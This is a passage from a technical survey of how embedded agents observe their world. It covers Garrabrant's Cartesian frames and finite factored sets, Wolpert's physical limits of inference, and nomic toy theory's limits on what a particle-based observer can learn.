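In the team version, the departure from exact observation is easy to describe, because the member responsible for rain affects the sunny worlds only by the price of an umbrella. The promise version discards the sunny worlds, so it leaves out that cost. Garrabrant prefers the team definitions for this reason, even though they are more complicated. He argues that a subagent with a very small effect outside its own part still makes sense. His argument is informal, but the example supports it. The effect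 that the promise version ignores can also be large, for instance when somebody predicts the agent's policy and acts on the prediction.

In reply to a reader, Garrabrant suggested a weaker notion that may come closer to ordinary usage. One first externalizes the event, then checks whether the agent observes it. By the original definition, an agent that chooses whether to carry an umbrella and which hat to wear can't observe whether it carries the umbrella, because it controls that. Once the umbrella choice is externalized, the agent chooses only the hat, and that choice can depend on the umbrella. This fits the common-sense view that someone can feel the umbrella's handle in her hand and pick a hat to go with it. The agent behind the drawn curtain still can't observe the weather under the weaker notion, because externalizing the weather doesn't change the agent's table.

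### How detail changes what is observable

Conditional policies have to produce exactly the same worlds as the options they copy, so observability depends on how much the worlds record. The machine that has to say whether a number is prime, from *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, has six strategies:

| Strategy | The number is prime | The number isn't prime |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and answer correctly | right, hot | right, hot |
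| Compute and answer incorrectly | wrong, hot | wrong, hot |
| Answer "prime" without computing | right, cold | wrong, cold |
| Answer "not prime" without computing | wrong, cold | right, cold |
| Waste energy and answer "prime" | right, hot | wrong, hot |
| Waste energy and answer "not prime" | wrong, hot | right, hot |

If the worlds leave out the temperature, the last two rows duplicate the two above them. The remaining four rows contain every combination of right and wrong answers, so the machine observes whether the number is prime. If the worlds include the temperature, the machine doesn't observe this. Combining the two cold strategies so that the answer is always right would need a row with "right, cold" in both columns, and there is none.

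The effect goes in only one direction. If the agent observes an event in a detailed description, it also observes that event in any coarser description that can still express it, because two identical worlds stay identical when the description leaves out details. The agent's control over such an event doesn't change, because whether it can ensure or prevent the event depends only on whether the worlds in a row belong to the event, and leaving out details doesn't affect that.

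The table also shows that an agent can observe less after gaining an option. Suppose the machine always runs hot, so it has only the four hot strategies. These contain every combination of right and wrong, so the machine observes primality even when the worlds record temperature. It no longer observes primality once it gains the two cold strategies, because it can't combine those two with each other. Removing columns, however, never makes an event unobservable.

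The same problem affects the umbrella agent if the worlds include its thoughts. On a rainy day, an agent that always carries an umbrella and an agent that carries one because it saw the rain both end up with an umbrella in the rain. But the second agent has thought about the weather, so a description that records thoughts puts the two in different worlds, and rain is no longer observable. An embedded agent's deliberation is part of its world, and following a conditional policy usually leaves some trace that following a fixed policy doesn't. In a complete physical description, such an agent may observe almost nothing of interest. To say that it observes the rain, a theorist has to leave the trace out of the worlds or settle for approximate observation.

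In epistemic logic, by contrast, recording more of an agent's local state can only add to what the agent knows, because it lets the agent distinguish points that it previously could not.

### How time changes what is observable

If the rows are plans for a whole year, the agent observes only what it can take into account from the first day. A fact it learns in June can't guide what it does in January, so it doesn't count as observable. Garrabrant illustrates this with two players, Yosef and Zoe, who together choose a three-digit binary number. Yosef picks the first digit, Zoe the second and Yosef the third, and each sees the digits already chosen. Zoe has four policies and Yosef has eight.

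| Yosef's first digit, then his rule for the third | Zoe picks 0 | Zoe picks 1 | Zoe copies the first digit | Zoe picks the opposite of the first digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, then 0 | 000 | 010 | 000 | 010 |
| 0, then 1 | 001 | 011 | 001 | 011 |
| 0, then copy Zoe | 000 | 011 | 000 | 011 |
| 0, then the opposite of Zoe's | 001 | 010 | 001 | 010 |
| 1, then 0 | 100 | 110 | 110 | 100 |
| 1, then 1 | 101 | 111 | 111 | 101 |
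| 1, then copy Zoe | 100 | 111 | 111 | 100 |
| 1, then the opposite of Zoe's | 101 | 110 | 110 | 101 |

The second digit isn't observable in this table. The column in which Zoe copies Yosef contains numbers with second digit 0 and numbers with second digit 1, which the lemma rules out for an observable digit. Deleting the last two columns, so that Zoe ignores Yosef, wouldn't make the digit observable either, because Yosef still couldn't make his first digit depend on it, even though he can use it when he chooses the third.

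Garrabrant expresses this by externalizing Yosef's first digit. The new table has four columns, one for each combination of the first two digits, and 16 rows, one for each rule that assigns a third digit to each combination. The second digit is now observable. Yosef has more options than before, even though he no longer controls the first digit, because the environment now chooses that digit and he needs a plan for both of its possible values. When he chose it himself, he didn't need a plan for the value he wasn't going to choose.

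The general definition treats a time as a partition *T* of the worlds, where two worlds are in the same part if their histories agree up to that time. A partition *V* is observable after time *T* if it is observable in the frame produced by externalizing *T*. Later times correspond to finer partitions. Garrabrant proves that as *T* becomes finer, the agent never loses an observable event and never gains a controllable one. In Yosef's case, the agent gains observable events and loses controllable ones.

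| Stage | What Yosef observes | What he can still control |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first digit | Only the two trivial events | His first digit, his third digit and some combinations of digits |
| After the first digit | Every fact about the first two digits | The third digit |
| After the third digit | Everything | Nothing |

At the last stage Yosef, like the bystander, has no choices left, so the claim that he observes everything is as empty as it was for her. But the sequence makes her case look less arbitrary, since every agent ends up in her position once its choices are over.

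The theorem is consistent with agents forgetting what they saw. Suppose that Zoe chooses a digit first, that Yosef sees it and chooses a second digit, and that he then forgets both digits before choosing a third. Zoe's digit isn't observable at any stage where Yosef still has a choice to make, because each frame in the sequence covers all the choices he has left, and he can't make his third digit depend on hers. It becomes observable only after he chooses the third digit, when everything is trivially observable because he has no choices left. To represent what he saw briefly, one would have to separate the choice of the second digit from the choice of the third. Garrabrant mentions that one can divide an agent into such time slices, although he finds it more natural to follow an agent from a given time onwards.

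Leaving out detail and letting time pass can both make a fact observable, and Garrabrant wondered whether a single definition could cover both. According to one reply, they are different. In the table for the prime-checking machine, replacing every cold world with the corresponding hot one has the same effect as leaving out the temperature, and primality becomes observable. The new table contains only four of the original eight worlds. Externalizing a partition only changes who makes which choice, so it keeps all eight worlds and can't turn the first table into the second, whatever the partition. This loss of detail therefore can't be treated as a passage of time, though a broader definition might still include both as special cases.

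## How do finite factored sets define observation?

A finite factored set is a finite set of possible worlds together with a way of writing it as a product of independent factors. Garrabrant developed the idea after his work on Cartesian frames and used it to redefine observation. Under this definition, an agent observes an event if, when deciding what to do, it can safely assume that the event holds.

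### Factors

A set of partitions, each with more than one part, factors a set of worlds if every way of choosing one part from each partition leaves exactly one world. *Finite Factored Sets* explains this definition using the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3. One partition separates the small numbers (0 and 1) from the large ones (2 and 3), and another separates even from odd. Every choice of one part from each partition leaves exactly one number. For example, 1 is the only number that is both small and odd.

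A third partition separates the inner numbers (1 and 2) from the outer ones (0 and 3), and it can replace either of the other two. The four umbrella worlds have the same structure. Their factors can be the weather and the umbrella, the weather and whether the two match, or the umbrella and whether the two match. The only other factorization has a single factor that separates all four worlds. Eight worlds have 1,681 factorizations, but a prime number of worlds has only one, because the sizes of the factors must multiply to the number of worlds.

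The choice of factors changes what an agent can affect. Suppose the factors are whether the agent carries an umbrella and whether that choice matches the weather. Those two together determine the weather, so the agent's decision about the umbrella affects whether it rains, which is absurd for real weather.

### Histories

The history of a partition is the smallest set of factors whose values determine which part a world is in. If the factors are the weather and the umbrella, the history of the weather contains only the weather, and the history of whether the umbrella matches the weather contains both.

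*Finite Factored Sets* gives a larger example from the Game of Life, in which each cell of the starting board is a factor. A cell's state depends on nine starting cells after one step and 25 after two. The talk compares histories to past light cones in physics, which contain everything that could have influenced an event.

Two partitions are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common. One partition is before another if its history is a subset of the other's, and strictly before it if its history is a proper subset. In the Game of Life, two distant cells are orthogonal until enough steps have passed for their histories to overlap.

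Garrabrant's main theorem is that two partitions are orthogonal exactly when they are independent under every probability distribution that makes the factors independent. Independence under one such distribution isn't enough. If two coins are fair, the result of the first is independent of whether the coins match. But if the second lands heads 51% of the time, a match has probability 51% when the first lands heads and 49% when it lands tails. The partitions aren't orthogonal because the first coin is in both histories. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) describes independence as a matter of whether one variable provides information about another, and orthogonality as a matter of whether the same source of randomness influences both.

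The theorem lets a theorist use statistics to choose between factorizations. Suppose the weather is orthogonal to the umbrella, so their histories share no factors. The umbrella and the match together determine the weather, so the weather's history lies within their combined histories, and therefore within the match's history alone. By the same argument, the umbrella's history also lies within the match's. If neither the weather nor the umbrella is constant, both are therefore strictly before the match in every factored set that fits the data.

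The definition of observation also needs orthogonality within an event, which is harder to define because conditioning can tie factors together. Once somebody learns that two coins match, the result of either coin determines the other. To allow for this, the history of a partition given an event *E* is the smallest set of factors that satisfies two conditions:

- within *E*, the values of these factors determine the part;
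- taking these factors from one world in *E* and the remaining factors from another always gives a world in *E*.

If *E* is the event that the coins match, the first coin alone fails the second condition, because taking the first coin from "both heads" and the second from "both tails" gives a mismatch. The history of the first coin given *E* therefore contains both coins. Two partitions are orthogonal given *E* if their histories given *E* share no factors.

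### What an agent can safely assume

Garrabrant represents an agent by a partition *A*, whose parts are the options open to it. Another partition, *W*, is a model of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. The agent observes an event *E* with respect to *W* if

- *A* is orthogonal to whether *E* holds;
- *A* is orthogonal to *W* given that *E* fails.

The first condition means that the agent's choice can't affect whether *E* holds. The second means that if *E* fails, the choice makes no difference to anything the agent cares about. The agent can then choose as if *E* were certain, because being wrong about *E* would do no harm. Observing *E* in this sense doesn't imply that *E* holds.

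Garrabrant notes that two puzzles in decision theory violate these conditions: transparent Newcomb violates the first, and counterfactual mugging violates the second. In transparent Newcomb, a predictor fills a visible box according to what it expects the agent to do. In counterfactual mugging, a payment after one result of a coin toss depends on what the agent would do after the other result.

This definition is far from the one for Cartesian frames, where an agent that observes an event always observes its complement too. Here, if an agent observes both, its choice is orthogonal to whether the event holds, and orthogonal to *W* in either case. Its choice is therefore orthogonal to *W* altogether, so nothing the agent does matters to the agent. Every agent observes the event that contains all the worlds, but only an agent whose choice is orthogonal to *W* observes the impossible event.

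Observing a question such as "is it raining?" therefore needs a separate definition. An agent *A* observes a partition *X* if *A* is orthogonal to *X* and can be divided into fragments, one for each part of *X*. Each fragment is a partition that must be orthogonal to *W* given that its part of *X* does not hold. Together the fragments must make up the whole agent, so their common refinement must be *A*.

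### A coin and two agents

Suppose somebody tosses a coin and an agent raises its left or right hand. If the agent can't see the coin, there are four worlds and two factors, the coin and the hand. Let *W* separate all four worlds.

The agent's choice is orthogonal to the coin, so the agent meets the first condition for observing heads. But given tails, the history of its choice and the history of *W* both contain the hand, so the agent fails the second condition. By the same argument, it doesn't observe tails. It doesn't observe the partition into heads and tails either. The agent has only two options, so any fragment must be either the whole agent or trivial. At least one would have to be the whole agent, whose choice matters whether the coin lands heads or tails.

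If the agent can see the coin, it has four policies. The factors are now the coin, what the agent does if the coin lands heads, and what it does if the coin lands tails. There are eight worlds, but *W* records only the coin and the hand the agent actually raises.

| Coin | Choice for heads | Choice for tails | What *W* records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | left | left | heads, left |
| Heads | left | right | heads, left |
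| Heads | right | left | heads, right |
| Heads | right | right | heads, right |
| Tails | left | left | tails, left |
| Tails | left | right | tails, right |
| Tails | right | left | tails, left |
| Tails | right | right | tails, right |

The history of the agent's policy contains its two choices, and the history of the coin contains only the coin, so the policy and the coin are orthogonal. The natural fragments are the choice for heads and the choice for tails. Given tails, the history of *W* contains only the choice for tails, so the choice for heads is orthogonal to *W*. Given heads, the choice for tails is orthogonal to *W* for the same reason. The two fragments together make up the policy, so the agent observes the coin.

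The agent as a whole still doesn't observe the event "heads". Its policy also includes a choice for when the coin lands tails, and if the whole agent assumed heads, it would have no reason to make that choice well. Only the heads fragment can safely assume heads, and it does observe that event.

### Why the policy needs two factors

This result depends on giving the policy two factors. The same eight worlds could instead have only the coin and the policy as factors, with four values for the policy. The choice for heads and the choice for tails would then both have the policy as their history. Given tails, the choice for heads would no longer be orthogonal to *W*, so the agent wouldn't observe the coin, even though its policies and their results would be the same.

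The theorem about probability helps explain the difference. When the policy is a single factor, the agent's policies can have any probabilities. For example, the agent might always choose the same hand for heads as for tails, and what it would do after heads would be evidence about what it does after tails. With two factors, the two choices have to be independent.

That is a strong requirement for an embedded agent. A left-handed woman may tend to raise her left hand whatever the coin shows. If the theorist includes her left-handedness as a factor that influences both her choice for heads and her choice for tails, then under this definition she doesn't observe the coin, even though she can see it. One reply is that *A* represents the options open to her, and her habits only make some of those options more likely. The theorist would then leave the habit out of the model or hold it fixed. But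 an embedded agent's choices have causes inside the world, and the definition includes no rule for which of them to leave out.

*Factored Space Models* gives a procedure that produces the right factors in this case. It starts from a causal graph, which has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences. For each variable, the procedure creates one factor for every combination of values that the variable's direct causes can take. If an arrow runs from the coin to the hand, it creates one factor for the coin, one for the hand after heads and one for the hand after tails. Without the arrow, it creates only one factor for the coin and one for the hand, which matches the agent that can't see the coin. An agent with *n* signals and *k* acts gets *n* factors with *k* values each.

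### Comparison with Cartesian frames

The partition *W* plays the same role as the level of description in a Cartesian frame. If *W* also recorded what the agent would have done after the other result, the choice for heads would affect *W* even after tails, so the agent wouldn't observe the coin. Making *W* coarser, like leaving detail out of a frame's worlds, can create observations but never removes them.

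But a frame uses the same set of worlds for what the agent observes and for what its choices must reproduce exactly. Factored sets separate the two. The agent in the earlier example sees only whether there are drops on the window, and drizzle may or may not leave drops. In its frame, whose worlds left out the drops, it observed nothing about the weather. In a factored set, the full worlds can include the drops even if *W* leaves them out. The agent's two fragments are its choice if there are drops and its choice if there are none, and it observes whether there are drops. It still doesn't observe the weather, because both choices can matter in drizzle. This result is closer to the ordinary meaning of "observe" than the frame's result.

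The fragments correspond to the team members in one of Garrabrant's eight definitions for frames, where each member has no power outside its own part of the partition. Garrabrant also describes a factored set with two factors as essentially a Cartesian frame over *W*, except that neither factor is designated as the agent. Such a model can't represent much observation, because an agent that is a single factor observes a partition only when its choice matters in at most one part. The agent that sees the coin needs a model with three factors, in which each fragment is one factor and the whole agent is the pair of fragments.

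Garrabrant thinks factored sets capture a meaningful notion of time and frames mostly don't. The coin example supports this. If the agent sees the coin, the history of the hand it raises contains all three factors, so the coin and the policy are both strictly before the act. The coin isn't before the act for an agent that can't see it. A frame's table gives only a hint of such an order. But poorly chosen factors can give the wrong order. For example, if the factors are the umbrella and whether it matches the weather, the umbrella comes before the weather.

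AXRP's interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021) uses a game of chess to introduce a harder problem about time. A player's move depends on her guess about her opponent's reply, and the reply depends on her move, so the move and the reply each seem to come before the other. Garrabrant suggests treating the guess as a coarser version of the later position, so that the guess can come before the move, and the move before the full position. This removes the circle and still treats the guess and the reply as closely related, but Garrabrant presents this idea as speculation.

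Factored sets also help explain why theorists often model an agent as choosing a policy rather than an act. Garrabrant changes a fact in a world by replacing the factors in its history with those from another world. This gives a single answer only if the fact determines every factor in its history. A policy meets this condition because it determines both of the agent's choices, but an act does not. If the coin landed heads and the agent raised its left hand, it could have raised its right hand because its choice for heads was "right", or because the coin landed tails and its choice for tails was "right". The question "What if it had raised its right hand?" therefore has no single answer unless we specify which factors to change.

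### Limits and later work

Orthogonality is all or nothing, so a very small effect rules out observation just as a very large one does. In the earlier example, the agent has to buy its umbrella the day before. If *W* records its money, the choice for rain slightly affects *W* on sunny days, so the fragment that makes this choice doesn't observe rain.

Garrabrant suggests that an agent could also assume orthogonality to simplify its decisions. An agent looking at a coin that landed heads might assume that its choice has no effect in the worlds where the coin landed tails. This may be only approximately true, but an embedded agent has to work with approximations. The suggestion fits the umbrella case, where ignoring the price does little harm. To know when the approximation is good enough, the agent would still need some measure of how much its choice matters in worlds where the event doesn't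 occur.

The original theory also requires a finite set of worlds. To see why, suppose a coin is tossed infinitely many times and the question is whether it lands heads infinitely often. Leaving out any one toss doesn't change the answer, so no toss belongs to every set of tosses that determines it. If the question's history contains only the tosses common to all those sets, the history is empty, and the question is orthogonal to itself even though it has two possible answers. Garrabrant thought this might be acceptable because, by Kolmogorov's zero–one law, the answer to such a question is "yes" with probability 0 or 1 if the tosses are independent.

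*A Theory of Structural Independence* (Mayer, 2024) extends histories and the main theorem to infinite sets by choosing a reference probability distribution and ignoring differences that have probability zero under it. An empty history is then the right result for the infinite coin tosses, because one answer is practically certain. Mayer also gives an example in which two reference distributions require different histories, so no single history works for every reference distribution. In a finite factored set, what an agent observes depends only on the worlds, their factors and *W*. An infinite version of the definition might also have to specify which events have probability zero.

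*Factored Space Models* restates the finite theory in terms of random variables and shows that it can represent relationships that causal graphs can't. Suppose a thermometer measures the temperature of a gas with some random error, and the temperature is the average energy of the particles. If we know either the temperature or the particles' energies, learning the other doesn't help us predict the reading, but the reading isn't independent of the two together. A factored set can have exactly this pattern of independence, but no causal graph can. Combining levels of description is useful for embedded agents, whose records are functions of the smaller parts that make them up. The paper uses the word "observed" differently, for any variable that is a function of the available data, whether or not an agent can act on it.

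Uncertainty about logic and mathematics remains a problem. Garrabrant had hoped to infer which mathematical facts come "before" others from the probabilities a reasoner assigns them before it has a proof. Two fair coins are enough to show the obstacle. The first coin's result is independent of the second's, and it is also independent of whether the two match, but those two facts together determine it. Orthogonality can't behave like this, because a partition orthogonal to two others is also orthogonal to their common refinement. Garrabrant expects this pattern to occur often among probabilities for mathematical statements, so it isn't clear how to infer an order from them.

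The definition of observation also has a weakness much like logical omniscience in epistemic logic. If a number is prime, it is prime in every possible world, so under the definition every agent observes that it is prime, even one that has never tried to factor it.

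## What can an observer made of physics learn about its world?

An observer made of physics is part of the universe, so its questions, records and answers are all physical facts. There are two main ways to work out what it can learn. Wolpert assumes no particular laws of physics and proves that every observer has questions it can't answer correctly. The other approach is to assume a simple classical physics and find the limits, which depend on which part of the observer serves as its record and on what the observer already knows about its instruments.

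### Inference devices

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, starts from the set of all possible histories of the universe. An inference device is a pair of functions on this set. The setup function *X* gives the device's starting state, including the yes-or-no question it is to answer. The answer function *Y* gives its answer. Each answer must occur in at least one history, but *X* and *Y* can otherwise be any functions.

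A quantity Γ is also a function on histories, with at least two values. The device infers Γ if, for each value γ, there is a setup *x* that occurs in at least one history and meets this condition:

in every history where *X* = *x*, the answer *Y* is "yes" exactly when Γ = γ.

For each value the quantity could have, some setup guarantees a correct answer to "does the quantity have this value?". For example, the umbrella agent at its open window infers the weather because it can consider either "is it raining?" or "is it sunny?" and will correctly answer whichever one it considers.

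Wolpert's main example is a scientist who configures an instrument, reads its display and answers a question about what it measured. The setup consists of the instrument's configuration and the question in her mind, and the answer is a state of her brain. The definition leaves out the display because it only carries information to her. If somebody films a falling tree and encrypts the film in a way she can't undo, she doesn't observe the fall by watching the film.

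The definition also doesn't specify when things happen, so it covers both prediction, where the event comes after the answer, and memory, where the event comes before the setup. Control is also a kind of inference. A device controls a quantity if, for each question about its value and each of the two answers, some setup makes the device give that answer and makes the answer correct. Someone at a light switch can make "yes" the correct answer to "is the lamp on?" by switching the lamp on. Cartesian frames distinguish observation from control, but Wolpert's definition requires only that the answer match the fact, regardless of which produced the other.

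This makes inference easy to achieve. Wolpert gives an example with only three histories, to which we can attach the weather.

| History | Setup | Answer | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | yes | rain |
| *b* | 2 | no | rain |
| *c* | 1 | no | sun |

Setup 1 always gives the correct answer to "is it raining?". Setup 2 always gives the correct answer to "is it sunny?", but only because this setup never occurs on a sunny day. The device therefore infers the weather, although in history *b* it may not have observed the weather. Wolpert accepts that a device can pass his test by being right by accident. This strengthens his impossibility results, since a device that fails his test would also fail a stricter one.

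### The question a device can't answer

No device infers its own answer function, *Y*. To do so, it would need a setup for the question "is your answer 'no'?". In every history with that setup, *Y* would have to be "yes" exactly when *Y* is "no", which is impossible. A setup must occur in at least one history, so no such setup exists.

The question doesn't have to mention the device. Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and position and could calculate the whole future. Suppose such an intellect is inside a deterministic universe whose histories never merge, and answers a question at eleven o'clock. The laws of physics carry all the states in which it answers "yes" at eleven forward to a set of states at noon. If the question is "Will the universe be outside this set at noon?", it is only about the state at noon, but the intellect's answer is always wrong, because the universe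 will be outside the set exactly when the intellect answers "no". Wolpert points out that putting the correct answer into the intellect's program wouldn't help, because the intellect still has to say "yes" or "no".

The proof uses only the fact that the setup, the answer and the quantity are all functions of the same history. It doesn't rely on chaos, quantum mechanics, the speed of light or the limits of computation, so it would apply even to a machine more powerful than any possible computer. It would not apply to an observer outside the world, because that observer's answer would not be one of the facts about the world.

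The limit on a single device is narrow. If there are at least three possible histories, every quantity can be inferred by some device. A second device may be able to answer the question that the first can't. But the two together form a larger device, which can't infer its own answer either.

### Two devices that ask about each other

Wolpert calls two devices distinguishable if every setup of one occurs together with every setup of the other in some history. He proves that two distinguishable devices can't infer each other's answers.

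Suppose that Alice and Bob could each infer the other's answer. Bob would have a setup for "is Alice's answer 'yes'?", which guarantees that his answer is the same as hers. Alice would have a setup for "is Bob's answer 'no'?", which guarantees that her answer differs from his. Since they are distinguishable, some history contains both setups, and in that history their answers would have to be both the same and different.

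The assumption is necessary because devices that aren't distinguishable can sometimes infer each other. It also has to cover all the devices at once. Wolpert shows that three devices can infer one another in a circle even if each pair is distinguishable, but not if every combination of their three setups is possible.

Whether devices are distinguishable depends on what is possible, not on how likely it is, so we can conclude little from the theorem about devices that are reliable but not infallible. Wolpert gives an example of two devices, each of which can ask either whether the other's answer is "yes" or whether it is "no". Suppose both ask the first question with probability 94%, and each of the other three combinations has probability 2%. Their answers agree when both ask the first question and otherwise differ. A device that asks the first question is then right 98% of the time, and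 one that asks the second is always right. They can be this reliable because the clash in the proof, though still possible, is rare.

A stronger limit applies if the two setups are statistically independent and each device is equally likely to be set to either of its two questions. A device scores 1 on a question if it is always right and 0 if it does no better than chance, and its overall score is the average for the two questions. The product of the two devices' overall scores can't be more than ¼. Both devices can score ½, for example by answering one question perfectly and doing no better than chance on the other. Wolpert notes the resemblance to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits a product of uncertainties, but he can't yet state a true counterpart because his model doesn't include distance or time.

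Wolpert also defines a way for one device to emulate another. One device strongly infers another if it can force the other into any setup while correctly answering either "Is the other's answer yes?" or "Is the other's answer no?" No two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not they are distinguishable. Suppose two devices, Alice and Bob, could. For any setup of Bob's, Alice would have a setup that forces it and makes their answers agree. Bob would then have a setup that forces Alice's and makes their answers differ. This second setup of Bob's would force his first, so the two would be the same setup, and Alice's and Bob's answers would have to both agree and differ. At most one device in a universe can therefore strongly infer all the others, a result Wolpert half jokingly calls a "monotheism theorem".

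### From inference to knowledge

The device with three histories infers the weather, but it can never say "yes, it is sunny". In 2017 Wolpert added conditions to rule out cases like this and called the result physical knowledge. Let *W* be a set of histories, such as all those in which it rains. A device knows over *W* that Γ = γ if one can assign a setup to each possible value so that

- each setup guarantees a correct answer to the question about its value, both inside and outside *W*;
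- within *W*, the setup for γ occurs at least once and the answer is always "yes";
- within *W*, the setup for every other value occurs at least once and the answer is always "no".

By this definition, the device with three histories knows that it is raining when it rains, but it never knows that it is sunny.

The first condition frees the theory from logical omniscience. Wolpert imagines a thermometer that can check whether the temperature is exactly ten degrees. It shows "yes" at ten degrees and "no" at both five and minus five. When it is ten degrees, its user knows that it is. It follows that the temperature is above freezing, but this setup can't be used to answer "is it above freezing?", because it would wrongly show "no" at five degrees. If the thermometer has no other suitable setup, the user doesn't know that it is above freezing. She could infer it, but Wolpert doesn't count being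 able to infer something as physical knowledge of it.

The same condition has less welcome results. A device can know "*A* and *B*" without knowing *A*. Or suppose a rain gauge reads "yes" only when it rains, but sometimes sticks at "no". In epistemic logic, its user knows it is raining whenever the gauge reads "yes", because that reading never occurs on a dry day. By Wolpert's definition she doesn't know this, even on days when the gauge works, because no setup guarantees a correct answer in every history. He mentions a weaker version, in which a "yes" must be right everywhere but a "no" need only be right within *W*. The gauge could then provide knowledge on days when it works, which seems closer to what people mean by the word. Wolpert describes physical knowledge as a strengthened form of inference, not as an account of ordinary usage.

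The impossibility results for inference also apply to knowledge, since a device must infer a quantity to know it. Every device has some quantity it never knows, and at least one of any two distinguishable devices never knows the other's answer.

### An observer made of particles

Wolpert's theorems don't determine whether an observer can measure something as ordinary as a particle's position and momentum. That depends on how the observer and the particle can interact.

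Robert Spekkens invented a toy theory that reproduces many features of quantum mechanics. Its particles have definite positions and momenta, but nobody can know more than half of these variables. Spekkens assumed this restriction and didn't explain how agents learn. Fankhauser, Gonda and De les Coves (2024), in *Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws*, keep his particles and their laws but drop the assumption. They model the agent as another collection of particles and derive a limit on what it can learn. They call the result nomic toy theory because it emphasises law-like interactions between the agent and other systems. Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026), in *The View from Within*, extend it to more kinds of observer.

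A system of *n* particles has 2*n* variables, a position *q* and a momentum *p* for each particle. Interactions are linear and preserve a quantity called the Poisson bracket. The bracket of a particle's position with its own momentum is 1, and the bracket of any other two variables is 0. Two quantities are compatible if their bracket is 0, so the positions of two particles are compatible, but the position and momentum of one particle are not. The difference between two particles' positions is compatible with the sum of their momenta, because the two contributions to the bracket cancel. At most *n* independent quantities, half the number of variables, can all be compatible with one another.

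Two further choices, the manifest variable and the ready state, define an observer. The manifest variable is the part of the observer's state that serves as its record. The record might consist only of positions, such as a pointer's position on a dial, or of the observer's whole state. The ready state is what the observer knows in advance about the equipment that enters the interaction. It can know nothing, the values of a half-set of compatible quantities, or the equipment's exact state.

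Measuring a particle's position shows how these fit together. Let the particle have position *q* and momentum *p*, and let the pointer have position *Q* and momentum *P*. One allowed interaction changes them to

*q*′ = *q*,  *p*′ = *p* − *P*,  *Q*′ = *Q* + *q*,  *P*′ = *P*.

If the pointer starts at *Q* = 0, its final position equals the particle's position. The measurement doesn't change the particle's position, so a second measurement would give the same result. But it does change the particle's momentum, by an amount that depends on *P*, which the ready state doesn't specify.

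The observer knows a fact in the sense of epistemic logic. Its record is the local state, and the interaction and the ready state determine which histories are possible. The observer needs background knowledge to interpret its record, but Gonda and colleagues don't require the record to contain that knowledge.

### Past, future and both

An observer can learn about the object's state before the interaction (retrodiction) or after it (prediction). A measurement is repeatable if an immediate second measurement of the same kind would give the same result, so what the observer learns about the object's past state is still true afterwards. Gonda and colleagues work out what the observer can learn in each case. In the table, "half" means the observer can learn any set of compatible quantities, and therefore at most half of the object's variables.

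| Record | Known about the equipment beforehand | Retrodiction | Prediction | Repeatable measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the observer's state | Nothing | half | nothing | nothing |
| Half the observer's state | Half | half | half | half |
| Half the observer's state | Everything | everything | everything | everything |
| The observer's whole state | Nothing | everything | nothing | nothing |
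| The observer's whole state | Half | everything | everything | half |
| The observer's whole state | Everything | everything | everything | everything |

The second row is the case that Fankhauser and colleagues studied in 2024, and its limit is exactly the one that Spekkens had assumed.

Prediction is harder than retrodiction for an observer that knows nothing about its equipment. The observer can learn an object's past state by swapping states with it, which leaves the observer in the object's old state. To predict, it needs a record that is correlated with the object's final state. But if the object and the equipment can start in any state, every combination of final states is possible, so the observer can't infer the object's final state from its record.

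The fifth row contains Theorem 3.8, which Gonda and colleagues consider their most important result. An observer whose whole state is its record, but which has only half the information about its equipment, can learn at most half of the object's variables by repeatable measurement. This observer's record of itself is complete, so the limit, which also appears in the second row, does not depend on an incomplete record.

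The proof starts with a repeatable measurement that reveals two quantities. Afterwards, the first is still present in the object, and the second is also in the record. Quantities that belong to different systems are always compatible, so the bracket between these two copies is 0. Interactions preserve brackets, so it was also 0 before the measurement. In terms of the state before the measurement, the two copies are the original quantities plus terms that involve only what the observer already knew about its equipment. Those known quantities are compatible with one another, so they add nothing to the bracket, and the two original quantities must have been compatible. The argument fails if the observer knows the exact state of its equipment, because the known quantities then include incompatible pairs whose brackets can cancel those of the object.

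The same observer can learn everything about an object's past or its future, and even both at once, but only half by repeatable measurement. Suppose the observer has two particles and knows that their positions are equal and their momenta opposite. These two facts are compatible and make up half of what there is to know about the pair. The observer then swaps the object's state with the state of one of its particles. It now holds the object's old state, so it knows the past exactly. It also holds the partner of the new state, so it knows the object's present state exactly. But the old and new states are unrelated, and a second measurement would give a different result. The limit therefore applies to what the observer can learn about the object's state while leaving what it has learned unchanged.

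This observer also can't choose which state the object ends up in. It can read the state from its record afterwards, but the state could have been anything. Gonda and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds generally for observers of this kind. The record can reveal the object's exact final state only if the interaction leaves every final state possible.

In the third row, an observer that records only half of its own state can learn the whole state of another object, but only if the observer is larger than the object. For example, an observer made of two particles can use their two positions to record the position and momentum of one other particle, but not the whole state of an object as large as itself.

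### Where the first information comes from

According to the table, how much an observer can learn by repeatable measurement matches how much it already knows about its equipment, whether that is nothing, half or everything. No process in the theory can produce this initial information, because no allowed interaction can turn an unrestricted state into a restricted one.

Fankhauser and colleagues argued in 2024 that an observer could choose to measure only when its own record happened to show the right value. The same three researchers, now writing as Gonda and colleagues, reject this argument. The record may rarely show the right value, especially if it has many possible values. More seriously, deciding whether to interact is itself a physical process. If the interaction depends on the initial state of one of the systems taking part, the overall change may not preserve the Poisson bracket,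 which the theory requires. Gonda and colleagues report that Hausmann, Nurgalieva and del Rio reached a similar conclusion in *Toys can't play* (2023), which models agents as physical systems inside Spekkens's theory.

The initial information therefore has to come from outside the theory. Gonda and colleagues suggest that the universe may have begun in a special, low-entropy state, and that living things draw on what remains of that order, for example in sunlight. Whatever an observer learns then depends on its equipment being in the state it assumes.

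The observer can learn at most half the information about the object because it starts with only half the information about its equipment, and the theory doesn't explain why it couldn't start with more. This weakens the claim to have derived Spekkens's principle. Gonda and colleagues acknowledge that the limit "does not come for free". But they do explain how a limit on preparing instruments becomes a limit on learning about everything else, which Spekkens's theory left open.

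### Two sources of limits, and what both leave out

Wolpert's limit comes from logic. Better instruments can't remove it, but it applies only to special questions, such as those that depend on the observer's own answer. The limits in nomic toy theory come from the allowed interactions and the ready state. They apply to ordinary questions about other objects, and they disappear if the observer knows the exact state of its equipment. Even then, the observer couldn't correctly answer "is your answer 'no'?". Wolpert's theorems don't prevent a device from learning a particle's position and momentum.

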